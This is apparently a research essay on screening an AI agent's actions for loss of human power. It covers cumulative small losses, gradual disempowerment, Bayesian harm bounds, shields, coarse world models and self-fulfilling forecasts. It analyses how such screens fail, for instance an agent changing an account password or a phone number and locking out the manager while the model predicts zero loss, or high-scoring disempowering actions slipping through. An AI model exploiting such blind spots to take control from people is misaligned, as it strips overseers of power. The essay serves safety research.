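Suppose the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and takes seven actions that each reduce the manager's power by 0.4 bits. Every action passes, but together they remove 2.8 of her 3 bits. She started with eight attainable goals and ends with the equivalent of 1.15.

A starting-state baseline blocks the second action, since the total would reach 0.8 bits, but it also counts bankruptcies and bad weather against the agent. The never-acted baseline blocks the second action too and leaves out the bankruptcies, but after a year of business it requires an uncheckable prediction of what the company would look like if the agent had never bought anything.

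A *ledger* is a possible compromise. The agent measures each loss against doing nothing at that step, adds up the losses, and stops when the total reaches a limit. Designers would have to decide whether gains reduce the total. If they do, the robot that saved the house can again use that gain to offset later losses. Otherwise, estimation errors accumulate. Suppose every action has a true effect of zero and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 bits. If only apparent losses count, the total grows by about 0.004 bits per action on average, so the agent reaches a limit of 0.5 bits after about 125 harmless actions.

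A ledger kept by one agent doesn't cover the combined effects of many agents. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence through many small shifts, even if no AI system seeks power or fails at its job. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, that need disappears. The result may resemble states that live on oil revenue, where governments tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another. For example, if a state supports citizens whose work has lost its value, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

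Suppose a thousand agents each reduce a person's power by 0.003 bits. Each agent is far below a pass mark of 0.5 bits, but together they reduce her power by 3 bits. To keep the total within 0.5 bits, each agent would need a limit of 0.0005 bits, which is probably too small for any estimate to resolve. Competition makes the measurement harder. Suppose that if one firm's agent declined to replace a department, a rival's agent would win the business and replace it anyway. The measured loss from the first agent replacing the department is then zero under either inaction baseline, and the same reasoning gives zero for the rival's agent.

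Society would need a separate record of its losses of power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. They warn that people have a reason to get round safeguards that sacrifice value, and a strict screen is such a safeguard. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Small losses accumulate whether or not that assumption holds, but the claim that they will continue until little power is left depends on it.

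### Delegation and lost control

A rule that counted every delegated task as a loss of human power would soon prevent an assistant from helping. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from displaced influence among their open research questions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites a category of *passive* loss of control, in which people delegate decisions that gradually become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. However, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, holds that deferring to an AI is neither a problem in itself nor a sign of disempowerment.

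*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence, so the resident who could take back her diary would not count. Heitzig and Potham's measure can treat this as a matter of degree, because a goal counts for less the longer it takes to attain. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day and $\zeta = 2$, a manager who must wait $n$ days before she can pursue any of her goals loses $2n\log_2(1/0.99) \approx 0.029n$ bits. A pass mark of 0.5 bits therefore allows handovers that she could reverse within 17 days.

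That calculation shows a loss only if the agent has stopped doing what she asks. While it obeys, she can reach her goals through it, and her measured power stays high even if nobody in the company remembers how to place an order. To discourage such dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest having the system assume that, with some small probability, it will start acting at random or even minimising human power. A stricter version would calculate her power as if the agent stopped working tomorrow. A handover that took six months of retraining to reverse would then fail by a wide margin, while one with a maintained manual backup would pass.

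### When the loss is uncertain

So far each action has had one known loss, but a world model gives probabilities for different possible losses. The table compares a 0.5-bit limit on the *expected* loss with a 5% limit on the *probability* of losing more than 0.5 bits.

| Predicted effect on the manager's 3 bits | Expected loss | Expected-loss limit | Probability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 0.4 bits | 0.4 bits | Pass | Pass |
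| 60% chance of losing 0.6 bits | 0.36 bits | Pass | Block |
| 10% chance of losing everything | 0.3 bits | Pass | Block |
| 4% chance of losing everything | 0.12 bits | Pass | Pass |
| 4% chance of losing everything, otherwise a loss of 0.5 bits | 0.6 bits | Block | Pass |

Like the constraint on long-term power, the expected-loss limit allows some gambles, including the one in this example, which has a one-in-ten chance of ruin. The probability limit rules out that gamble but doesn't account for the size of the loss in the bad case. Designers could set several probability limits, such as a 5% chance of losing more than half a bit and a 0.1% chance of losing more than 2 bits.

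Risk also accumulates over repeated actions. If every action carries a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 25 actions is $1-0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. To keep the total at 10%, each action's chance would have to stay below 0.42% over 25 actions, or below about 0.001% over 10,000.

All of these limits also assume that the probabilities are right. Suppose an agent has 90% confidence in a model that predicts a 1% chance of a large loss, and 10% confidence in a rival model that predicts a 60% chance. The average, weighted by confidence, is 6.9%, so an agent with a limit of 10% would act, even though the rival model may be right. A more cautious screen uses the worst prediction among the models that are still plausible, but this requires deciding which models those are.

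### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for choosing the plausible models and proves a guarantee for it. The agent starts with a list of models, called *theories*, each a complete account of how observations arise, and a *prior* probability for each. As data arrive, it uses Bayes' rule to update the priors to *posterior* probabilities. Harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't, such as "the manager loses more than 0.5 bits".

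The agent ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest chance of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. Suppose there are four theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Share of itself and those above | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
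| A | 70% | 1 | 1% |
| B | 20% | 0.22 | 2% |
| C | 9% | 0.09 | 30% |
| D | 1% | 0.01 | 90% |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent keeps A and B and estimates the chance of harm at 2%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it keeps C as well, and the estimate is 30%. With $\alpha = 0.005$, it keeps all four, and the estimate is 90%. A plain average gives 4.7%, so a large $\alpha$ can be less cautious than averaging.

The guarantee concerns the true theory, $\tau^*$. If its prior probability is $p$ and $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at every time and for every action $a$:

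$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid a,\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{i\ \text{kept}}\Pr(\text{harm}\mid a,\tau_i)$$

The proof shows that the evidence is unlikely ever to turn strongly against the true theory. When the true theory generates the data, the probability a rival theory assigns to those data, divided by the probability the true theory assigns to them, averages at most 1. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior therefore starts at $1/p$ and never rises on average. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a chance $\delta$ of ever growing by a factor of $1/\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta p$. Any theory with a posterior above $\alpha$ is on the kept list, because the combined posterior it has to match can't exceed 1.

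The result doesn't require the observations to be independent, which matters because an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. If the observations are independent, a simpler rule that uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm works after enough data. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list. A coarse world model is almost certainly not the true theory, and neither are its rivals. The theorem also needs exact posteriors, which are infeasible to compute for large models, and a value of $\alpha$ based on the prior of the true theory, which nobody can identify. With a thousand equally probable theories and $\delta = 5\%$, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues list approximation errors among the open problems and leave gathering data about harm to future work.

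They tested the rule on an "exploding bandit", a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards. A reward above a threshold blows up the machine and ends the game, so the actions with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. The agent considers 1,024 equally probable theories and chooses its actions by a softmax rule of strength 0.5. Before each choice, a *guardrail* removes every action whose estimated chance of harm exceeds a limit. Each game lasts at most 25 steps, and each result is an average over 10,000 games.

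With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. It rejected few actions when $\alpha$ was close to 1, and the machine often exploded. Values in between performed about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. When an action's true chance of harm was one half, large values of $\alpha$ usually led the guardrail to underestimate that chance. With 1,024 theories, the theorem gives no guarantee once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001, so the guarantee probably applies only where the guardrail rejects nearly every action.

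That is a lot of false blocks, and more data may not remove them. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories can agree with any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates safe actions. The experiment was also small, and the true theory was on the list, so it shows how often caution leads to false blocks under favourable conditions.

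The rule also helps a screen that relies on instruments or surveys to detect lost power. Suppose harm means real harm in one theory and recorded harm in another. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence can separate the two theories, and a small enough $\alpha$ probably keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, even though both theories have fit all the evidence equally well until then.

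### When nothing passes

A more cautious screen discards every action more often. Heitzig and Potham's suggestion that long-term power should never decrease fails whenever power is falling for reasons the agent can't stop. It also rules out ordinary irreversible acts. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent that must always be able to restore the starting state can't break an egg to make an omelette, however valuable the omelette is. A pass mark above zero allows breaking the egg but doesn't help when every action reduces power by more than the mark.

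If the baseline is doing nothing at this step, waiting always passes, because its loss is zero by definition. But doing nothing can itself be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Because the baseline already includes the crash, spilling coffee over the seats incurs no penalty. Or suppose an agent runs a resident's heating during a frost, and she would lose 2 bits of power to burst pipes if it did nothing. With a pass mark of 0.5 bits, the agent may take any action that reduces her power by up to 2.5 bits. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general. Defining one for a particular task may be easy. The heating agent's default could be to hold the house at 15 degrees, and the purchasing agent's could be to renew existing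 orders month by month.

Asking a person is often better than waiting. Heitzig and Potham analyse a case where a person wants one of two things done and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The agent acts only after she has confirmed her choice a set number of times, and starts again if any answers conflict. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, her capability is 0.891 if the agent never asks for confirmation, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice. A second confirmation takes more time and prevents hardly any further mistakes. The model leaves out fatigue, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests may start to approve them without real checks. A screen that blocks too much can therefore also tire the people who have to decide instead.

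The agent could instead take the action with the smallest predicted loss. In the closing-supplier example, the manager loses 2 of her 3 bits if the agent waits and 1 if it takes the best action. Suppose she loses all 3 if it takes the wrong action. Let $p$ be the probability that she answers in time, in which case the agent takes the best action, and let $q$ be the probability that the agent would pick the best action without her answer.

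| Default | Expected loss | With $p = 0.8$, $q = 0.85$ | With $p = 0.2$, $q = 0.85$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $2$ | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Ask | $2-p$ | 1.2 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Take the least harmful action | $3-2q$ | 1.3 bits | 1.3 bits |

Acting alone is better than asking when $q$, the agent's chance of being right, exceeds $(1+p)/2$, where $p$ is the chance that she answers. If she answers 80% of the time, the agent has to be right more than 90% of the time, but this threshold falls to 60% if she answers only 20% of the time.

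The agent estimates $q$ with the same world model it used to reject every action. If the actions failed because that model is unreliable, the agent's choice of the least harmful one is unreliable too, and waiting or asking is safer. But if they failed because all the plausible theories predict that things are getting worse, waiting is the one response known to be bad. An agent that keeps several theories can distinguish these cases by checking whether their predictions differ. Designers could let it act alone only when the predictions match and someone can later reverse the action, since choosing the least harmful action by default has no pass mark to limit the loss.

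## Predicting losses with a coarse model and limited lookahead

A screen applies its pass mark to a predicted loss, so it depends on the model that makes the predictions. That model also has to be quick. If the purchasing agent can take any of ten actions each day, there are 10 billion possible sequences over the next ten days. The agent can avoid listing them by working backwards from the last day, one state at a time, but the amount of computation then depends on the number of states. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the company give about a billion states, while ten give only 1,024, and the agent would have to calculate the manager's chances in each state for every possible goal.

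*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes, made with finite computing resources. Under this definition, every world model is coarse to some degree, and the safety of a screen depends on which details the model drops.

### Merging states

Two detailed states can be merged without making predictions less accurate if people have the same power in both and if, for every action, both lead to each merged state with the same probability. For example, rain at the warehouse probably doesn't affect what the manager can buy, so the model can leave it out.

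Other mergers cause the screen to miss the losses it is meant to detect. The company orders its components through an online account, and the coarse model has a single state, "account works", for two detailed states, one in which the manager holds the password and one in which only the agent does. The agent considers changing the password without sharing the new one, perhaps because security guidelines recommend regular changes. If the manager then had to work without the agent, she would go from eight attainable goals to one, a loss of 3 bits. In the coarse model the account works both before and after the change, so the predicted loss is zero.

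Changing the pass mark can't correct this. When both sides of the comparison are the state "account works", the measured loss is zero whatever power the designers assign to that state, so even a screen that tolerates no loss will pass the action. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in self-driving cars and robots. Two predicted futures may look alike on video and have similar short-term movements, even though in one a guardrail and a neighbouring car leave no room to swerve. If the learned state has dropped that difference, a later risk score cannot reliably recover it. Better-calibrated probabilities don't help either, because the model assigns no probability to a hazard it doesn't represent.

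Ordinary training does little to make a model keep such details. Who holds the password matters only on days when the manager needs the account and the agent fails to help. If that happens one day in a thousand, a model that leaves out the password predicts the other 999 days just as well. The Shanghai team also points out that rare failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data.

Ma and colleagues suggest testing which details to keep by varying one piece of evidence, with the task, the candidate actions and the length of the prediction held fixed, and checking whether the choice of action changes. Designers of a screen could split one merged state at a time, rerun the screen, and keep the split if any verdict changes. Splitting "account works" by who holds the password would show the loss immediately, but someone has to think of that split. Ma and colleagues also want training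 to penalise errors in predicted risk and in predicted chances of recovery, so that the learned states keep the information needed for those predictions. They present these ideas as a research proposal and do not claim that it guarantees safety.

### Cautious and average models

Suppose a coarse model has a single action, "sign a contract", for both the flexible and the exclusive contracts in the purchasing example. In the past, 90% of the company's contracts were flexible and did not reduce the manager's power, while 10% were exclusive and reduced it by 2 bits. An *average* model predicts the mean of these losses, while a *cautious* model predicts the largest loss that the detailed world allows.

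| Model | Predicted loss, flexible contract | Predicted loss, exclusive contract | Result with a pass mark of 0.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0 bits | 2 bits | Passes only the flexible contract |
| Average | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits | Passes both |
| Cautious | 2 bits | 2 bits | Blocks both |

The average model produces a false pass, meaning that it lets a harmful action through. The cautious model produces a false block for nine in ten contracts, but it can guarantee that there will be no excessive loss. If the true state is on the model's list of possibilities today, and the model includes everything that could follow from each item on the list, then the true state will also be on tomorrow's list. So if no possibility on any of these lists involves an excessive loss, no excessive loss will occur. The guarantee fails if the designers left a possibility out, and past data can't prove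 that they didn't. An average model is easier to build but has no comparable guarantee, and its averages are wrong if the mix of contracts changes.

The state "account works" doesn't record whether the manager holds the password, so she might have 3 bits of power in it or none. Neither a cautious model nor an average one can distinguish waiting from taking her password away. A cautious comparison uses the highest possible figure for the baseline and the lowest for the outcome, so it predicts a possible loss of 3 bits even from waiting, and the screen blocks it. If she holds the password in 95% of cases, an average model assigns her 2.85 bits before and after any action that keeps the account working, so the screen passes all such actions. Only splitting the state by whether she holds the password will help.

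A cautious model is still useful as a first check. The actions it passes need no further checking, so the agent can run its detailed model only on the actions that the cautious one blocks. If the cautious model passes 60 of 100 candidates, and a detailed check takes a thousand times as much computing as a coarse one, this cuts the total computing by about 60%. An average model would be unsafe as a first check, because actions it wrongly passed would never reach the detailed model.

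### Shields

Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, have used cautious models to restrict agents since well before the current interest in human power. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to automatically generate a *shield*, a program that prevents the learner from breaking a safety rule. The designers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the manager can always stop an order", and supply an *abstraction*, a coarse model of what the environment might do.

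The standard construction treats this model as a game in which the agent chooses an action and the environment then chooses any outcome the abstraction allows.

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

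The manager can enter an account with her password or, if the password has expired, by resetting it through her phone. The agent considers replacing her phone number with its own, and the provider allows only one such change. Step 1 marks the state in which she has neither a valid password nor a registered phone. Step 2 then marks the state in which she has a valid password but no registered phone, because the password might expire whatever the agent does. The shield therefore forbids changing the number, even though she could still enter the account the day after the change.

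If the abstraction is complete and the agent starts in an unmarked state, the agent never breaks the rule, however long it runs. It also always has an allowed action, because the procedure marks any state without one. A screen that considers one action at a time does not guarantee this and can end up rejecting every available action.

The shield needs only the rule, the abstraction and the system's observable behaviour, so it can restrict a neural network that nobody understands. In all of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and they usually learned better, perhaps because they spent less time on disasters. The tests used tasks for which the researchers could write an abstraction. They argue that some abstraction is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, because without one nobody could know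 which actions to permit.

That requirement is hard to meet for human power. Every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so 20 facts give about a million and 40 give about a trillion. The designers also need a rule that each state either keeps or breaks. They could calculate a lower bound on the manager's power in each coarse state and mark the states where it is below 2.5 bits, but this sets a fixed floor, which has the drawbacks of a starting-state baseline. If they also assume that the environment always produces the worst outcome, the procedure could mark every state and leave no shield, because the manager might fall ill or forget her password in almost any state. Probabilistic shields avoid this by limiting the chance of breaking the rule, but they depend on the model's probabilities being right.

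*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) covers shields for rules whose parameters can vary. A power screen would need this kind of shield if its pass mark or its list of people changed. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers shields that preserve *liveness*, the requirement that something useful eventually happens, which a screen that blocks everything fails.

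### How far ahead to look

A shield's marking procedure has no time limit, but most agents can predict only a set number of steps ahead. Suppose the manager can cancel a contract in the first 30 days, after which it binds her for ten years, and the supplier doubles its prices after a year. An agent screening for financial damage would need to predict a year ahead, while one screening for loss of power would need to predict only 31 days ahead, because she loses her options when the cancellation period ends. Loss of control often comes before visible harm, which is a practical reason to measure it.

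With ten days of lookahead, the agent would sign the contract and not predict the loss until day 21. It could still cancel in time, unless cancelling requires two weeks' notice. The lookahead therefore has to be at least as long as the time needed to undo the action.

Looking further ahead gives prediction errors more time to build up. *World Models*, a survey (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each step right, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting all of 20 steps right is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. Over 50 steps, the chance falls to 36%.

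A more general bound doesn't need independent errors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most by which the model's one-step probabilities can be wrong, for any set of next states, in any state and under any action. For a fixed plan and any event $E$ in the next $n$ steps,

$$\big|P_{\text{true}}(E)-P_{\text{model}}(E)\big|\;\le\;1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\;\le\;n\varepsilon$$

To see why, imagine the real world and the model running side by side from the same state, matched so that they take the same step as often as possible. While they are together, they take the same next step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, so they stay together for all $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. They can differ on $E$ only if they have separated. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such results *simulation lemmas*, after one by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh.

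With $\varepsilon$ at 2% and 20 steps, the two probabilities can differ by up to 33 percentage points. A predicted 1% chance of losing power then guarantees only that the true chance is at most 34%, so it can't show that a plan meets a 5% limit. Keeping the difference within one percentage point would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.05%. This is a worst case, and most prediction errors probably have nothing to do with who controls the account. But the bound also requires $\varepsilon$ to hold in every state the plan might reach, including states missing from the training data, so an average error of 2% in testing isn't enough to show that the bound applies.

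Longer steps can make predictions more reliable. Predicting 20 weeks one day at a time takes 140 steps, and at 98% accuracy per step the whole prediction is right only 6% of the time. A model that learned to predict whole weeks would get all 20 right 36% of the time, even with only 95% accuracy per week. But it may miss a lockout that begins on Tuesday and ends on Thursday.

Ma and colleagues argue that harm can still accumulate over many acceptable decisions, even when the system predicts further ahead. For example, a slightly pushy merge onto a motorway may cause no collision but set off a chain of braking behind the car. They propose that the system keep a record of its failures and near misses, including which assumption failed and whether recovery worked, and use it to revise later predictions. They would also have the system make short predictions in familiar situations and longer,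 more detailed ones when the room for recovery is shrinking.

### Scoring the last predicted state

A chess program that cannot search to the end of the game searches some moves ahead and scores the position it reaches. A screen can similarly predict $H$ steps and then estimate how much power people would have from there on. Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure makes this easy when its uncertainty parameter $\rho$ is 1. If $x(s)$ is the shortfall of power in state $s$ and $\hat X(s)$ is an estimate of the total future shortfall from $s$ onwards, then

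$$X(s_t)\approx\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma_r^{k}\,x(s_{t+k})+\gamma_r^{H}\,\hat X(s_{t+H})\Big]$$

Any error in the final estimate is multiplied by $\gamma_r^H$. With a discount factor $\gamma_r$ of 0.99 and $H = 20$ steps of lookahead, 82% of the error remains, and with a discount factor of 0.9999, 99.8% remains. A screen for permanent losses needs a discount factor very close to 1, so the final estimate can determine nearly the whole result.

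Scoring the last state by the power people have at that moment is simpler but less reliable. If the agent looks 20 days ahead at the contract with the 30-day cancellation period, the manager still has all her options on the last predicted day, and the contract passes. If her laptop is away for repair on that day, she may instead appear to have lost most of her power, and the screen blocks a harmless repair. An estimate of long-term power would avoid both mistakes, but learning one requires examples of long-run outcomes, which are slow to collect.

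Predicting recovery is a more modest option. Ma and colleagues suggest training a model to estimate whether a vehicle or robot could recover from a predicted state if a specified backup controller took over. For the manager, the model would estimate whether her staff could place orders by hand within a week if the agent stopped. Such training needs many examples of failure. If designers include a higher proportion of failures than occurs in reality, they have to recalibrate the probabilities afterwards, or the model will overestimate the chance of failure.

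### Convenient models

These choices can lead to mistakes that favour the agent or its makers. Heitzig and Potham warn that a world model's training, level of detail and list of goals could all lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. Suppose a company tests two purchasing agents. One distinguishes flexible contracts from exclusive ones and earns 6. The other treats them as the same, approves the exclusive contract and earns 10. If the company keeps the more profitable agent, it unintentionally selects the model that misses the loss of power. For the same reason, it might keep a model of human behaviour that assumes staff can learn a new ordering system in a day.

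Designers can reduce this danger by judging the world model only on its accuracy, not on how many actions pass the screen. But accuracy is also a risky target when predictions affect what happens. If a company reads a forecast that its purchasing staff will soon be unable to work without the agent, it may stop training them and make the forecast come true. A predictor rewarded for the accuracy of its released forecasts could learn to make self-fulfilling ones.

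A screen avoids one version of this problem because it predicts what *would* happen if the agent took an action. If it predicts a large loss and blocks the action, the prediction isn't wrong just because no loss follows. But people still react to the verdict. For example, a manager who knows that a contract passed the screen may not read it.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a predictor that learns to approximate Bayesian probabilities from a fixed set of data. No part of the training may reward, rank or select a version of the predictor based on the consequences of releasing its answers. If those consequences later become known, they may be included as ordinary observations in the data for a new training run.

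The system records measurements, completed computations and proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as claims somebody made. If a supplier says that customers can leave at any time, the system records only that the supplier said so. The predictor separately assigns a probability to the hypothesis that customers can in fact leave. A screen needs this distinction because the people who write contracts often have an interest in how much power the other side thinks it has.

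A forecast can change the events it predicts, so the predictor treats its release as an intervention from outside. It can then estimate how likely a loss would be if a forecast of 10% were announced, without taking the announcement as evidence about the past. The surrounding program searches for a forecast that remains correct once announced. If there are several, it chooses by a criterion that people have written down and can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm.

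The same program contains a *guardrail* that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a set amount or more compared with withholding it. With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2% (a rise of 0.70 in log-odds) but release one that raised it from 40% to 50% (a rise of 0.41). Designers who used this rule in a power screen would therefore probably want a limit on the probability as well.

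Bengio and colleagues also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with a hidden aim. They group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective, and let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. If training raises the share within a group by at most a factor $C$, the probability that it produces a dangerous predictor is at most $C\times R$. They expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated misjudgements. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the probability of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

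They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative. A coarse model's errors can be far from independent. A predictor that merges the two password states makes the same mistake every day in every company, so a single flaw produces all 10,000 errors. The safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, so it leaves out many of the failures a coarse model would cause.

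Another part of the argument uses symmetry to rule out some kinds of steering. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and a forecast of "up" makes "up" more likely. A predictor steering the number towards 5 would forecast "up" whenever it was below 5, including at 3 and −3. The symmetry condition rules this out because a predictor that pushes the number up at 3 must push it down at −3. The predictor could still steer the number towards 0, which satisfies the condition.

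The design is far from a working system. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting text into facts and claims must achieve, but give no complete algorithm for doing it. Neither $C$ nor $R$ can be computed directly in practice. A search for dangerous predictors would refute the claim that $R$ is small if it found many, but would not prove the claim if it found none. The argument also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option, and it requires a separate check that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to serious harm.

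### Answering with a range

When several forecasts would come true if announced, a system that chooses among them influences the result. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. A forecast of 10% would discourage them and come true, while a forecast of 90% would attract money and also come true. A forecast of 80% would come true too, but only precariously. Earlier proposals avoid the choice by having the system estimate how likely success would be if nobody saw the answer. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, because the person who asked will read the answer.

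His oracle, a system that only answers questions, reports a set of probabilities instead of one. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of the event if the oracle announces the set $C$, and let $f(\varnothing)$ be the probability if it gives no answer. The oracle reports the smallest set for which

$$C=\{f(C') : C'\subseteq C\}$$

Someone who hears the answer may narrow it down to any smaller set $C'$ and act on that. The equation ensures that the resulting probability is still in the original set, and that every value in that set could result from such a narrowing. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest solution exists. To find it, the oracle starts with the empty set and adds the probability that would result from giving no answer. It then adds the results of announcing each set it can form from the values so far, and repeats this last step. In some cases the process has to run to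 a limit.

Heitzig also has a simpler version of the oracle that reports an interval. Suppose the purchasing staff have a 4% chance of losing the ability to work without the agent if nobody makes a forecast. A forecast of $p$ discourages them from practising and changes the chance to $0.02+0.8p$. Announcing 4% raises the chance to 5.2%, and announcing 5.2% raises it to about 6.2%. Repeating this moves the figure towards 10%, which would be correct once announced. If the effect of announcing a range lies between the effects of announcing the values in it, the oracle reports 4% to 10%.

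Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could use such ranges to decide whether to go ahead, abstain or defer. With a limit of 5%, a screen could pass an action if the whole range was below the limit, discard it if the whole range was above, and refer it to a person if the limit fell inside the range, as it does here. A screen based only on the prediction for the case where nobody sees the forecast would use 4% and pass the action.

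Warnings can also lower a risk, because people take more care when they hear that it is high. If the chance of a loss is 6% without a forecast and $0.12-0.5p$ after a forecast of $p$, only a forecast of 8% is self-consistent. The smallest interval runs from 6% to 9%. A single number would be more informative here, and the oracle could not exploit a choice between forecasts.

Even if the oracle has no choice about what it reports, its designers must still choose how to define the set of values it reports. In a numerical version of the founder's example, the chance of success without a forecast is 40%, and the smallest set contains 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. A set that includes every self-fulfilling value would run from 10% to 90%, which gives the founder very little information. For a screen, the wider set is safer because the smallest set could leave out a high risk that would become real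 if people expected it, but the wider set would also wrongly block more actions.

Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the effect of forecasts that nobody announces. The range covers only people's reactions to the forecast, so if the world model merges the two password states, the oracle could report a narrow range around a badly wrong figure.

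## Scoring what passes, and how this finds the screen's mistakes

Actions that pass the screen go to the evaluation stage, which gives each one a score $S(a)$ and passes the scores to the choice rule. This stage has fewer actions to consider, so it can use a more detailed world model than the screen does. In the basic version of the rule, the score ignores how much an action would reduce people's power, so it does not penalise that harm in any action the screen wrongly lets through.

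### What the score can measure

The score can be the value of the task, as in the purchasing example, or it can measure how close an action comes to a requested target. If the manager asks for a deal worth about 6, the agent can score each action as minus its distance from 6, so a deal worth 10 scores −4.

A third option is human power itself. When Heitzig and Potham softly maximise power, their agent scores an action by

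$$Q(a)=-\log_2\mathbb E\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]$$

where $L(s')$ is long-term human power in the next state. With this score, the agent gains nothing by taking control away from people. But if the same model predicts power for both stages, an action whose effects it overrates will pass the screen and then rise to the top of the ranking because of the same error.

### One false pass is enough

Suppose the coarse model estimates the exclusive contract's loss at 0.4 bits instead of 2. The pass mark is 0.5 bits, so the contract passes. The table shows how often an agent using a softmax rule of strength 1 then chooses each action.

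| Action | Value | Probability, scoring by value | Probability, scoring by distance from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Ask the manager first | 5 | 0.7% | 26.5% |
| Sign the flexible contract | 6 | 1.8% | 72.0% |
| Sign the exclusive contract | 10 | 97.6% | 1.3% |

An agent that scores by value signs the exclusive contract as often as it would with no screen. The target makes this much less likely because value beyond what the manager asked for counts against an action. The target would help less if control made it easier to hit. An exclusive contract worth exactly 6 would tie with the flexible one.

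The more candidates an agent considers, the more likely the screen is to pass a disempowering one by mistake. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 candidates, of which 100 would disempower someone, and the screen has a 1% chance of wrongly passing each of those 100. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Suppose also that the disempowering actions have the highest scores, because control is useful for the task. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action that passes will then take a disempowering one about 63% of the time. An agent that chose at random from the actions that pass would do so only about 0.1% of the time, because on average only about one in 900 of them is disempowering. To reduce the 63% to 1%, the screen would need an error rate of about 0.01% per disempowering action.

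If all 100 predictions depended on a single fact and were right or wrong together, the chance of a false pass would be only 1%. But a mistake about that fact would let all 100 actions through, and the agent would probably repeat the mistake in every similar decision. The calculation also assumes that the candidates weren't selected for their ability to pass. A trained policy that proposes whatever earned reward in the past could learn to propose the kinds of action that the screen wrongly accepts.

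### Objectives that leave something out

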